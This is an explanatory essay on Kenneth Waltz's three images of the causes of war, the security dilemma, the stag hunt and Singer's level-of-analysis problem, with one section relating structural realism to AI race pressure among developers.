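# Waltz's Third Image and the Idea of Structural AI Risk

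## Anarchy, self-help and the idea of structural risk

In the study of international politics, a structural explanation traces an outcome to the situation the actors are in rather than to their aims or character. In a British army memorandum of 1903, for example, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should extend a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build a line. He reasoned that if only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. He recommended building. A Russian officer who reasoned the same way would have recommended it too, and both empires would have paid for railways that left neither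 of them safer.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) quotes the memorandum in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* and points out that Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither side builds. Both governments would have preferred that to two useless railways, but neither could make the other hold back, so each would have had to trust the other. The pressure to build therefore came partly from the situation and partly from how Nicholson had framed the choice. Readers can check any structural argument in the same way, by asking whether the actors had more options than it assumes.

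### Anarchy

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules, rather than disorder, its everyday meaning. When two governments dispute a border, no authority above them will enforce a judgment the way court officers would in a contract dispute between two companies. Anarchy in this sense can coexist with long periods of peace, busy trade and many treaties.

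Without an authority above them, states can fail to cooperate even if they all want peace. Jervis illustrates this with the stag hunt, which he takes from Rousseau. Some hunters set out to trap a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they catch it. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: a share of the stag, a rabbit for himself while the others wait, everyone chasing rabbits, and waiting at his post after someone else has left. For states, the stag stands for cooperation and disarmament, and the hunter left at his post is a disarmed state among armed ones. The hunt can fail even though every hunter prefers the stag, because a hunter who suspects that another may leave has a reason to leave first, and if he voices the suspicion he gives the others a reason too.

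Some made-up numbers show how much trust the hunt needs. Suppose that, for each of two hunters, a share of the stag is worth 4, a rabbit is worth 3 if the other man stays and 2 if both leave, and waiting in vain is worth 0. If a hunter puts the chance that the other will stay at *p*, then staying is worth 4*p* to him and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so he does better by staying only if *p* is above two thirds. If he will starve when he goes home with nothing, and we count that result as −4 instead of 0, *p* must be above six sevenths, about 86 per cent, before staying is the better choice. He likes stag as much as before and thinks no worse of his companion, but being let down would now hurt him more. Jervis regards the fear of that outcome as the strongest force behind the whole problem.

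Cooperation is harder to achieve in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other game that writers on arms races use. The top two outcomes in each player's ranking are swapped, so each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. If the game is played only once, a rational player will defect however much he trusts the other side. It therefore matters which game a pair of rivals is in, because assurance about the other's plans can lead to cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma a player who is sure his rival will cooperate can only use that knowledge to exploit him.

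Governments also face a problem that the hunters don't. A leader who sincerely wants to leave things as they are cannot ensure that his successors will want the same, so a rival has to consider who may be in charge in ten years as well as who is in charge now.

### Self-help and the security dilemma

Self-help is the condition of actors who must provide for their own security because no one else has a duty to do it for them. Jervis gives the example of Japan before the Second World War, which pushed into China and Southeast Asia partly because no international authority could guarantee it foreign supplies in wartime. A generous government can be in this condition as easily as a greedy one. Allies can help, but they too decide for themselves whether to act. In an article summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that without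 an outside authority a state cannot be sure "that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy."

Self-help also leads to the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes others less safe. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where nervous householders can put bars on their windows or avoid dark streets without alarming law-abiding people. States have few measures as harmless as that. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that only Britain was at risk, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring the British any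 nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy as an instrument against Britain, but in any quarrel Germany's own colonies and trade were at the mercy of the British fleet, which the Germans knew and the British tended to forget.

The security dilemma is worse for some states than for others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could take a relaxed view of small wars and revolutions on the Continent because it would still have time to act once an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on all sides, so it would already be in grave danger by then, and a revolution abroad could stir up its own subjects. The Austrian statesman Metternich therefore claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs, a doctrine British leaders rejected. Both countries lived under the same anarchy, but geography did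 much to make the dilemma milder for Britain. Jervis adds that weapons matter too, because where defending is easier than attacking, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours.

Beliefs also matter, because decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel. When American officials and scientists argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Its advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Both camps faced the same rival in the same anarchic system, but they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind.

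### Kenneth Waltz and the realists before him

Waltz (1924–2013), an American scholar, did the most to put anarchy at the centre of the subject. In *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz (1959) sorted explanations of war by whether they find its main cause in human beings, in states or in the system of states, and called each of these views an "image". In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he defined structure strictly and built a general theory on that definition.

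In a preface to the 2001 edition of his first book, Waltz recalls that the idea for it came while he was cramming for his orals at Columbia in the spring of 1951. He found that authors who claimed to write about the same subject kept contradicting one another, realised that he could sort them by where they placed the cause, and scribbled the scheme on a sheet of paper. Some months later, after the army had sent him to Korea, he received a letter saying that the department's tenured members did not understand what he proposed to do but agreed that he should go ahead.

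Historians of the field date Waltz's theory slightly differently. Campbell Craig (2025) writes in *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz* that Waltz founded structural realism, also called neorealism, in 1959 and completed the model two decades later. Waltz thought his 1959 book laid the foundation for a theory of international politics but did not present one. The effect of his 1979 book is less in doubt. The political scientist Jack Donnelly counted how often the word "anarchy" occurs in books on international relations and found an average of 6.9 uses before 1979 and 35.5 afterwards.

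Waltz was a realist. Realism treats international politics as a contest for power and security among self-interested states, and its adherents trace it back to the ancient Greek historian Thucydides. The realists just before Waltz, now called classical realists, mostly started from human nature. Hans Morgenthau (1978) opened his six principles of realism in *Politics Among Nations*, a textbook first published in 1948, with the claim that politics is governed by objective laws that "have their roots in human nature." Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, reached a similar starting point through Christian doctrine. According to Providence's *Reinhold Niebuhr and the First Image* (2021), he started from human beings, limited in power and knowledge and capable of both altruism and brutal selfishness, rather than from the domestic make-up of states or the anarchy between them.

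This contrast is a little too neat, at least for Morgenthau. Cristol (2009), in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau*, argues that the six principles were a product of a particular historical moment and that they simplify and distort his wider theory. Cristol suggests that the first principle, about human nature, is perhaps the furthest from the rest of Morgenthau's work. Waltz therefore breaks more clearly with the textbook version of Morgenthau than with Morgenthau's work as a whole.

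Waltz still broke with explanations that blame war on bad leaders or bad states. He argued that states balance against one another because they all live under anarchy, whether or not anyone is malevolent. He also expected little from improving the states themselves. He wrote that states of any kind could stay reliably at peace under anarchy only if all of them were perfect and remained so. Someone who blames war on bad leaders can hope for better ones, but if Waltz is right, the better leaders will inherit the same neighbours, the same uncertainty about them and many of the same reasons to arm.

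### Structural risk from AI

People who write about the dangers of AI use a vocabulary that sounds similar. They call it misuse when someone uses a system to do harm, as in a fraud with a cloned voice, and an accident when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds a third category, structural risk, which arises from how AI shapes, or is shaped by, the incentives and environment of many actors, without misuse or malfunction being the main cause.

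Race pressure, the most discussed example, is the incentive to develop or deploy AI faster and less cautiously because a rival may do so. The managers of a frontier developer, a company that builds AI systems among the most capable in existence, may want three more months of safety testing but still release now because they expect a competitor to release next week. The competitor's managers may be reasoning the same way about them. This is close to Nicholson's railway, but a large difference is that companies, unlike states, have governments above them that can make and enforce rules. Anarchy in Waltz's sense describes relations between the United States and China, but it applies to two companies in California only by analogy, so an argument that moves from one case to the other needs to justify the analogy.

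If AI race pressures come from structure, a reader of Waltz's first book might well conclude that people can hardly change them. The political scientist David Singer wrote in a review of the book that its approach "seems to leave us with the feeling that World War III is inevitable". Craig thinks that a consistent structural realist would have to accept that conclusion, because anarchy persists and so the great powers will fight sooner or later, whatever their leaders and citizens want. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would make appeals for restraint futile.

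Waltz's definition of his task supports a weaker claim. In a passage that Craig quotes from the 1979 book, Waltz writes that to explain is "to say why the range of expected outcomes falls within certain limits". Outcomes can still vary within those limits, and much depends on how wide the range is. Waltz did not behave like a fatalist either. In 1959 he mocked those who predicted that each new weapon, including dynamite, would end war, but from the 1980s he argued that nuclear weapons did keep the states that had them from fighting one another, because any leader could see what such a war would mean. Craig considers this argument a departure from the theory because it depends on what leaders understand and want. Waltz, writing after the Cold War, saw no conflict. He held that nuclear weapons had changed how some states provide for their security, but that international politics "remains a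 self-help arena."

Whichever of them is right about consistency, the nuclear case separates two claims that are easily confused. The first is that anarchy will last, which few people on any side of the AI debate dispute for the coming decades. The second is that anarchy determines how much pressure states put on each other while it lasts. The examples of Austria and Britain count against the second claim, and so does Waltz's view of nuclear weapons.

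## Waltz's three images of the causes of war

*Man, the State, and War* starts from the cures people propose for war. Waltz argues that anyone who offers a cure has already assumed a cause, so readers can test the cure by examining that cause. A cure aimed at the wrong cause does little good, just as a skilful appendectomy does little for infected tonsils. If wars come from human wickedness, new constitutions won't stop them, and if they come from anarchy, converting individuals won't do much.

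Waltz's three images locate the causes of war in human beings (the first), the internal order of states (the second), and the system of states (the third). He first called them "levels of analysis", but his wife persuaded him to use "image". He came to think "image" more accurate, because people who think in levels easily suppose they may pick whichever one suits their subject. People who share an image can still disagree about almost everything else. For example, two writers can both hold the first image even though one thinks wars will never end because human beings are bad and the other thinks wars will end once human beings improve.

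### Human nature

The optimists among first-image thinkers want to educate people or redirect their energies. Beverley Nichols, a pacifist writing in the 1930s, thought that war would vanish in a generation if the peace campaigner Norman Angell became educational dictator of the world. The American philosopher William James believed that people's warlike impulses were too old to remove, but that governments could divert them by drafting young people to mine coal, build roads and wash dishes. The pessimists think the defect in human nature cannot be repaired, so they recommend living with it through strong government at home and a balance of power abroad. Augustine traced war to original sin and Spinoza traced it to passions that overpower reason, and in the twentieth century Niebuhr and Morgenthau argued along similar lines.

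Waltz objects to explaining war by human nature because a search for causes is an attempt to account for differences, and human nature did not change between 1910, when Europe was at peace, and 1914, when it was at war. He compares the explanation to a runner's saying he lost because "I ran too slowly." The answer is true, but a coach would learn more by asking about the runner's shoes, training or sleep. Human nature is also too easy to fit to the evidence, since murders can be cited as evidence that people are bad and acts of charity as evidence that they are good.

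Waltz adds that the pessimists don't rely on human nature when they discuss specifics. Niebuhr called political and economic causes "secondary", but his practical advice depends on them, because only they differ between a democracy and a tyranny. Morgenthau recognised that people who compete for scarce goods with no arbiter will struggle for power even if nothing they want is evil. This explains the struggle by the situation people are in, although Morgenthau kept returning to a lust for power as the deeper cause.

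The objection works against explanations based on a fixed human nature, but Waltz's first image also includes human behaviour, which varies. Someone who blames the Napoleonic Wars on Napoleon is citing a cause that was present in Europe in 1805 and gone by 1825. Waltz needs a different argument to answer that, for instance that an ambitious ruler can do so much damage only where no authority can stop him.

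Waltz also kept some role for human nature. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) rejects only the assumption that an innate lust for power is enough by itself to cause war. *Man, the State, and War* also allows that human failings explain why every political arrangement is imperfect. *Structural realism, classical realism and human nature* (2009) goes further and relates Waltz's account of human nature quite closely to the older realist tradition.

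### The internal order of states

Second-image thinkers hold that bad states cause wars and that good states would live in peace, so they want to reform states. They disagree about what makes a state good. Marx's criterion was the ownership of the means of production, Kant's was republican government, and Woodrow Wilson's was democracy and national self-determination.

The liberals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries believed that the real interests of all peoples agree and that only their rulers profit from war. In the early 1790s Thomas Paine wrote that taking sovereignty away from every king in Europe would remove the cause of war. He did not expect monarchy to last another seven years in the enlightened countries. Jeremy Bentham proposed an international court with no power to coerce, because he trusted public opinion to make states obey. Richard Cobden, the British free-trade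 campaigner, asked the House of Commons in 1849 to support treaties of arbitration, so that governments would settle their quarrels as private individuals do.

Waltz thinks Cobden misunderstood how individuals settle their quarrels. People accept a court's judgment because someone can force them to, and few defendants would go to jail voluntarily. Liberals such as John Stuart Mill had come to see that free competition within a country also sometimes needs a government to keep it fair, because a large firm could sell at a loss until it had ruined its smaller rivals. There is no government above states to enforce judgments or keep competition fair.

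The liberals also disagreed about how bad states would become good ones. Cobden was prepared to wait for trade and education to change them. The Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini asked what use it was to preach non-intervention while despots intervened wherever they liked, and in 1853 he told the English that their duty was war. Waltz has little faith in either course, because waiting leaves the peaceful states at the mercy of the others, and a crusade for peace has no natural stopping point, especially when other governments have missions of their own. In 1880 Dostoevsky believed that Russia would bring brotherly harmony to Europe, and in 1948 the Chinese Communist leader Liu Shaoqi believed that the peoples of the world had to free themselves from capitalism before they could live in peace.

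Even if the reforms succeeded everywhere, good states would still have disputes, and each would have to decide how far to trust the others to settle them fairly. Waltz argues that they could do without enforcement only if all of them were close to perfect.

### The socialists in 1914

Waltz's longest example is the socialist parties of Europe. They believed that capitalist states cause wars and that workers everywhere share a single interest, and they planned to act on that interest together through their federation, the Second International. Their resolutions of 1907 and 1910 committed the workers and their members of parliament to do everything they could to prevent a war. This wording hid a disagreement between Jean Jaurès in France and Keir Hardie in Britain, who wanted to threaten a general strike and insurrection, and most of the German socialists, who thought that capitalist states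 would fight anyway and that the only hope was to end capitalism soon.

On 4 August 1914 the German Social Democrats, the largest of the socialist parties, voted unanimously in parliament to fund the war. Large majorities of the French and British socialists also backed their governments. The resolutions had allowed socialists to fight in a defensive war, and each party concluded that its own country was fighting one. The Germans feared conquest by the Tsar, the French feared the German army, and most of the British decided to support the war when Germany invaded Belgium.

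A few weeks earlier, the French socialist Jules Guesde had explained to his party's congress why a general strike was so risky. He said nobody could make sure that the workers of every country would strike at the same moment, and even if they did, the country with the best-organised workers would come to the most complete halt and its enemies would crush it. The German party was in that position, because the more it held back the German army, the more it would help the Russian one. So a party could sincerely want peace and still have a good reason not to act on its promise.

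Lenin at first thought the news from Berlin was a lie spread by the capitalist press. When it turned out to be true, he still maintained that the working class had a single interest. He argued that capitalists had bought off some of the workers and that most of the rest did not yet understand that interest. A disciplined party would have to make them act on it. Waltz observes that Lenin was in a sense right, because if a programme needs millions of people to act as one and they don't do so voluntarily, somebody has to force them.

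The episode is strong evidence that people with a common aim may fail to act together, but weaker evidence about whether socialist states would live in peace, since socialists governed none of these countries. Besides fear of foreign armies, the German party had a motive that came from inside the state. It had won more than four million votes and almost a third of the seats at the last election, and it risked losing that position if it took no part in a victory or was blamed for a defeat. Waltz's more direct example of conflict between socialist governments is the quarrel between Tito's Yugoslavia and Stalin's Soviet Union, a kind of split that the sociologist Max Weber had predicted some thirty years earlier.

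### Rousseau's stag hunt

Waltz takes the third image mainly from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hobbes and Spinoza had explained conflict among people without government by imagining them as already proud or grasping. Rousseau replied that people pick up such vices in society, so the vices can't explain why conflict begins. He asked instead what happens when people who have lived apart first come to need one another.

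In Rousseau's story, five men who have only just learned to speak and understand each other meet by chance when all of them are hungry. A fifth of a stag would satisfy each man, so they agree, as far as their limited language allows, to trap one together. But a hare comes within reach of one man, and since it is enough to satisfy him, he grabs it and the stag escapes.

This version differs slightly from Jervis's, in which every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. Here, the hunter who takes the hare eats as well that evening as he would have on venison. The other four lose out immediately, and he loses out later if they refuse to rely on him again.

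Waltz considers what a perfectly reasonable man would do in the place of the hunter who leaves the stag hunt to catch a hare, rather than assuming that hunger overcame his judgment. Such a man has a reason to stay at his post, because in the long run he will do better among people who have learned from experience that cooperation pays. But he also knows that if he lets the hare go by, the next man may leave to chase it, and then he will have nothing. To be sure of the stag, all five hunters would have to see their interest alike, choose the same method, agree instantly on how to respond to anything unexpected, and trust one another to stick to the plan. Spinoza would have called the man who went after the hare irrational, but Rousseau considers him neither irrational nor wicked.

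The story shows that a joint project can fail without anyone being malicious or stupid, but not that such projects must fail. The five men are near-strangers on a single hunt and have no way to punish a deserter. Men who hunted together every week would have more reason to stay. The story also doesn't explain war by itself, because four men go hungry but nobody attacks anyone. To explain war, Rousseau has to add that a state that wants peace may still think of striking now because it fears that its neighbour will have the advantage later.

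Rousseau's remedy for individuals was government. He wrote that nobody would bother to cultivate a field if the first comer could strip it of its crop. Some people therefore set up rules and the means to enforce them, and the rest had to do the same because they could not compete with organised groups. The matching remedy for states would be an authority above them all. World federalists embrace it, but Kant feared that a world state would become a terrible despotism and then collapse into anarchy again. Waltz allows that someone might reasonably prefer a permanent danger of war to a world tyranny. Anyone who accepts Rousseau's diagnosis but rejects that remedy, or thinks it out of reach, has to make do with the balance of power.

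### Permissive and efficient causes

Waltz counts the decisions of people and states as efficient causes of war, the ones that bring on a particular war at a particular time. He counts anarchy as a permissive cause. It does not start wars, but it allows them to happen because, in his words, "there is nothing to prevent them."

The Crimean War shows the difference between efficient and permissive causes. In October 1853 William Gladstone, then a British cabinet member, held that a Russian victory over Turkey would endanger the peace of Europe and that Britain had to oppose it, whatever the sacrifice. John Bright thought that only a danger to England itself could justify going to war. Britain went to war with Russia the next year. Gladstone's fear of Russian power and the cabinet's decision to fight were among the efficient causes. The permissive cause was the absence of any authority that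 could restrain Russia, impose a settlement on Russia and Turkey, or keep Britain out. Gladstone and Bright reached opposite conclusions under the same anarchy, so anarchy alone can't explain why Britain fought.

Waltz says that a full explanation of war needs all three images. People and states supply the forces that make policy, and the state system is the framework in which those policies interact. Someone who looks only at the framework won't know what any government will try, but someone who ignores it will misjudge the results. Waltz thinks Cobden did the latter when he pointed out that no state would be in more danger if all of them halved their armaments at once. Cobden may be right about that, but a government deciding whether to disarm also needs to know what the others will do if it goes first.

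### Anarchy is constant too

If human nature cannot explain why peace in 1910 gave way to war by 1914, because it did not change between those years, then anarchy cannot explain it either, since there was no world government at any point in that period.

Waltz can accept this because he uses anarchy to explain why wars keep recurring, and leaves the outbreak of any one war to its efficient causes. In his 1988 article, he also argues that the causes people find inside states do not vary closely enough with the outcomes they are supposed to explain. Monarchies, republics and communist states have all gone to war, which suggests a cause common to all of them. But human nature is also common to all of them. A follower of Niebuhr could call sin the permissive cause of war and explain the timing by particular quarrels, and Waltz's distinction would support that account as well as it supports his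 own.

Waltz has a better answer if we compare life inside states with relations among them. Human nature is the same in both settings, but only people inside a state live under a common government. Augustine thought that without a government people would slaughter each other until none were left, and Spinoza noted that they must be on guard against one another until they unite under a common authority. So anarchy varies from place to place, if not from year to year, and the danger of violence seems to vary with it. But Augustine also remarked that the size of the Roman Empire had bred worse kinds of war than those against foreign nations. A common government reduces violence when it works, and whether it works depends partly on the people and institutions under it, so the other two images still matter.

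Waltz also objected that blaming war on human nature draws attention to a cause nobody can alter and away from causes people can. Anarchy can change in principle, since people have put governments over themselves before, but over the few years in which a statesman has to act, it is about as fixed as human nature. By Waltz's own advice, that statesman should spend most of his time on efficient causes.

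Suganami's *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009) finds several conceptual and logical errors in the steps that lead to the third image. He traces them partly to Waltz's attempt to fit three rival estimates of the main cause of war into one picture of world politics, which requires separating actors from their situation and large-scale questions from small-scale ones. These distinctions make the constancy problem easier to see. Waltz faults human nature as an explanation because it can't show why a particular war broke out, but he credits anarchy with answering a different question, why wars recur. This uneven treatment is evident in the text whatever Waltz's motives, but an essay published by E-International Relations attributes it to favouritism, arguing that he wanted to promote the third image as well as describe it.

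Anarchy, as a permissive cause, also does not establish the inevitable great-power war that Craig reads into the theory. Even if nothing prevents a war, whether someone starts one depends on whether efficient causes keep arising, and how often. Suppose, with invented figures, that anarchy persists and the chance of a great-power war is 1 per cent every year. The chance of at least one such war is then about 63 per cent over a century, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If anarchy persists but the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, because governments grow more cautious or have less to fight about, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 18 per cent.

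### The democratic peace

The form of government varies between countries and over time, so it meets the standard Waltz set when he dismissed human nature. The best evidence for the second image is that established democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against one another, although they have fought many other states. Scholars call this pattern the democratic peace.

Earlier liberals claimed more than that. Cobden said in 1849 that self-governing peoples, such as those of England, France or America, would check any government that wanted war. England fought in the Crimea a few years later, and Waltz notes that Cobden's opposition to the war cost him his seat in Parliament. During the First World War the American ambassador in London, Walter Hines Page, declared that no democracy would begin an unprovoked career of conquest. Dean Inge, an English churchman, replied that Page should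 ask a Mexican, a Spaniard, a Filipino or a Japanese. Such cases refute the belief that democracies are peaceful towards everyone, but they are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about pairs of democracies. Scholars still argue over whether the Spain that fought the United States in 1898 counts as a democracy.

Kant had suggested that such a peace might hold because people who would have to do the fighting would be slow to choose war if the decision were theirs. He thought republics of that kind might keep a common law among themselves with no power to enforce it. Waltz found this inconsistent, because Kant thought individuals needed a state to enforce the law before they could behave well, but hoped states could manage without an enforcer. The record since then supports Kant more than Waltz did. Pairs of democracies and pairs of dictatorships both lack an authority above them,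 so anarchy can't explain why democracies are less likely to fight each other.

In his 2001 preface, Waltz replied that the democratic peace is a thesis, or "a purported fact", and not a theory. That is fair, since scholars still dispute the explanation, and part of the pattern may come from the Cold War, when most democracies stood together against the Soviet Union. But a regularity can count as evidence before anyone has explained it. Waltz also repeated his old demand for perfect states, which is an objection to a stronger claim than the evidence requires. In the opening pages of the 1959 book, he himself suggested that "Can we now have peace?" may be the wrong question, and asked more modestly whether we can have peace more often than in the past. A peace among democracies that usually holds would be a large gain by that measure.

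In his other reply, Waltz warned that if democracy is the one peaceful form of government, then any means of spreading it can seem justified, and peace becomes "the noblest cause of war." He had in mind the Clinton administration's aim of "enhancing democracy" abroad. The warning is about how governments may use the finding and doesn't affect whether the finding is true.

The demand for perfection is partly prudent, because a neighbour's democracy may not last. But governments worry about this much more with some neighbours than with others. No higher authority could stop Norway or Sweden from attacking the other, yet neither prepares for such an attack.

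## The level-of-analysis problem

Textbooks now usually present Waltz's three images as "levels of analysis", a term he had dropped by the time he published the book. David Singer did much to bring it back, titling his review of the book *International Conflict: Three Levels of Analysis* (1960). Singer accepted Waltz's three levels, arguing that classes, parties and pressure groups affect world politics mainly through the state and so don't need levels of their own. But he doubted that the state system was the most important cause of war, and suggested that how decision makers perceive the system and respond to it might matter more. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb fits his suggestion, since both camps faced the same rival.

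A year later, in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, Singer (1961) treated the choice of level as a general problem of method. He complained that he and his colleagues had "roamed up and down the ladder of organizational complexity", writing about individuals, social classes or coalitions of states as the moment required. He credited Waltz with raising the issue, but only in connection with the causes of war.

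### Singer's two levels

Singer compares two levels of analysis, the international system and the national state. He doesn't treat individuals as a separate level, but includes them within the state as officials whose perceptions affect its policy. He judges each level by how well a model built on it describes, explains and predicts events.

No model describes everything accurately. Singer compares choosing a level of analysis to choosing a map. A Mercator projection increasingly distorts distance and direction towards the poles, and a polar projection distorts them towards the equator, so the user has to decide where errors will do the least harm. When accurate description and good explanation conflict, Singer puts explanation first. He thinks prediction is less demanding than either, because anyone can predict that a slow car will speed up when the driver presses the accelerator, but far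 fewer people can explain why.

Scholars who study the whole system can see patterns that a study of one country would miss, such as how often coalitions form and break up, or how long a distribution of power lasts. They also avoid having to investigate dozens of governments. But they lose detail, and Singer thinks they tend to overrate the system's influence on states and underrate states' influence on the system. They also have to assume that all states want much the same thing. His example is Morgenthau's assumption that statesmen act in terms of interest defined as power. This assumption is too simple if "power" has a narrow meaning, because governments differ widely over their national interest, and if the meaning is broad, it explains as little as a psychologist's claim that everyone seeks self-realisation.

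Singer's most serious doubt is whether scholars who treat states as billiard balls can establish causes. They can show that a certain pressure and a certain response tend to occur together, but he argues that they must also find out what happened inside the government in between to show that the pressure produced the response. He reports the opposing view, that a deduction from a coherent theory may explain as much as a large amount of unreliable data, but he doesn't adopt it.

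At the national level, scholars can compare states, ask how governments come to have their goals, and examine what officials believed. In Singer's example, a man who steps out of a tenth-storey window will fall whatever he thinks about gravity, but his beliefs about gravity strongly affect whether he steps out. This research takes much more work, and it tempts people to exaggerate the differences between countries, usually in favour of their own. Singer found that most of the main American textbooks published since 1945 presented the world in terms of the American national interest and gave the Soviet Union so much attention that they could have passed for studies of American foreign policy.

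He concludes that the system level gives the more complete picture, that the national level gives better explanations, and that neither has a clear advantage in prediction. Scholars may use different levels in different studies, but they must not switch levels within a study.

This rule rests on his claim that statements made at different levels can't simply be combined. For example, one proposition might be that the system tends to split into two blocs when its two most powerful states are in conflict. Another might be that a powerful state in conflict with a rival of about equal strength will press its weaker neighbours to join its side. Both could describe the early Cold War, but the second doesn't establish the first, because the neighbours might refuse. To derive the first from the second, a scholar has to add a claim about when weak states give in, a step Singer calls translation. If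 a scholar supplies it, there seems to be little wrong with using both levels in one study, and Singer allows in a footnote that a model might cover both. His rule is more useful as a guard against what LibreTexts' *Levels of Analysis and the Changing Ambitions of a Discipline* calls cherry-picking, which is gathering evidence from whichever level supplies it.

### Waltz's objection

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz complained that Singer had turned the problem into a matter of the investigator's choice. If levels are like maps, a scholar who ignores the system has a less complete picture but hasn't made a mistake. Waltz thought the system has effects of its own, so a scholar who leaves it out will get the causes wrong. Whether he is right depends on how the world works, not on what scholars prefer to study.

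The complaint is slightly unfair to Singer, who wrote that scholars must not choose a level by whim or habit and should weigh the drawbacks of each. But he did judge the levels mainly by their usefulness for research, and he expected scholars to move between them as their needs changed.

In his 2001 preface, Waltz gave a further reason for preferring "image". He wrote that nobody can see international politics directly, so explaining it requires forming a picture that leaves some things out to concentrate on what seems fundamental. Unlike picking a level, which only means deciding where to look, holding an image therefore means making a claim about what is fundamental, and that claim may be false.

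Singer and Waltz also seem to disagree about which level explains more, largely because they want to explain different things. Singer prefers the national level because it lets him trace how governments make foreign policy, whereas Waltz wants to know why wars recur whatever the governments are like.

### Units and levels

International relations scholars often treat "level of analysis" and "unit of analysis" as the same thing. Moul (1973) called this a common practice and followed it himself. Yurdusev (2007), in *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"*, argues for keeping them apart. The unit is what someone studies, such as a state or a leader, and the level is the context in which they study it. Barry Buzan, in his chapter of Booth and Smith's *International Relations Theory Today*, similarly distinguishes the thing whose behaviour we want to explain from the source of the explanation.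 For example, a scholar can take one state as the unit and explain its conduct by the international system, its constitution or its president's temperament.

The difference clears up a dispute about Morgenthau. Waltz put him among first-image thinkers. Singer, in a footnote to his review, said he would call Morgenthau a third-image analyst. He reasoned that Morgenthau starts from forces in human nature, but his whole theory is about how states behave within the state system. Both descriptions are accurate, because Waltz was sorting by where Morgenthau places the cause and Singer by what Morgenthau studies.

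Units can also contain other units. In *Explaining and Understanding International Relations* (1990), Martin Hollis and Steve Smith contrast the international system with the state, the state with its bureaucracies, and a bureaucracy with the individuals in it. A foreign ministry is therefore one part of the system when we study the government, but the whole system when we study the ministry's officials. At each stage, a scholar can use the whole to explain its parts, or the reverse.

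Sources of explanation don't have to match these sizes. In a scheme summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, Buzan and Richard Little name three: structure, process and interaction capacity. By interaction capacity they mean how well a system can carry ideas, information, goods or violence from one member to another. The railway to Seistan would have increased it by letting Britain and Russia send troops against each other more quickly, without changing either country's form of government or creating an authority above them.

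Other writers have proposed more schemes. Onuf (1995), in *Levels*, observes that the problem has shifted from choosing a level to choosing a scheme of levels. There may be no single best scheme, because one that helps explain a state's foreign policy may be useless for explaining how long alliances last.

### Hitler's appointment in 1933

Scholars who agree on what they are explaining and where each cause lies may still disagree about whether the causes compete or combine. In *The second image reversed*, Gourevitch (1978) gives a short account of Hitler's rise in which they combine. He writes that the Great Depression did not by itself bring Hitler to power, because German history, institutions, parties, classes and key individuals were also needed. But he cannot imagine that these would have been enough without the millions put out of work by the contraction of the American economy after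 the crash of 1929.

The details support him. In 1928 the Nazi party won less than 3 per cent of the vote. By July 1932, with about six million Germans unemployed, it won more than 37 per cent. The slump is a large part of why Hitler could become chancellor in 1933 but not in 1928, and much of the slump came from outside Germany.

The slump doesn't explain why this happened in Germany and not in the United States, where about a quarter of workers were unemployed in 1933. The reasons lie mostly inside the two countries. Germany's republic was only fourteen years old, and many of its judges, officers and landowners disliked it. Its constitution let the president appoint a chancellor without a parliamentary majority and sign emergency decrees for him.

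We need to look at particular people to explain why President Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933, after refusing the previous August. The slump and the constitution don't explain why he changed his mind. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who wanted to return to office, persuaded Hindenburg that a cabinet full of conservatives could control Hitler. Hitler had held out for the chancellorship when others offered him less.

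These three answers don't contradict one another, because each compares what happened with a different alternative. It would be a mistake to ask what percentage of the result belongs to each level, because causes that make each other more dangerous don't have separate shares. In an invented example, a country's chance of becoming a dictatorship within ten years is 1 per cent in ordinary times, 3 per cent with either a severe slump or a fragile constitution alone, and 40 per cent with both. In a country with both, ending the slump would lower the chance by 37 points, and so would repairing the constitution. Those reductions add up to 74 points, but the country's chance was only 39 points above the ordinary level.

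Causes at different levels do compete when someone claims that one makes another irrelevant. The claim that any industrial country with so many unemployed would have become a dictatorship implies that German institutions didn't matter, and the American case is evidence against it. Hollis and Smith raise a different difficulty. They distinguish explaining conduct from outside, by its causes, from understanding it from inside, by the actors' own reasons, and they doubt that anyone can combine the two into a single account. Papen's belief that he could control Hitler belongs in the second kind of account, but it seems possible to include it in a causal one too, since Hindenburg might have refused again if Papen had not held that belief and pressed it on him.

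### The second image reversed

The title of Gourevitch's article refers to Waltz's second image, in which the internal order of states affects what happens between them. Gourevitch looks at influence in the opposite direction, arguing that war and trade shape domestic politics, including which groups hold power and whether the government is democratic or authoritarian.

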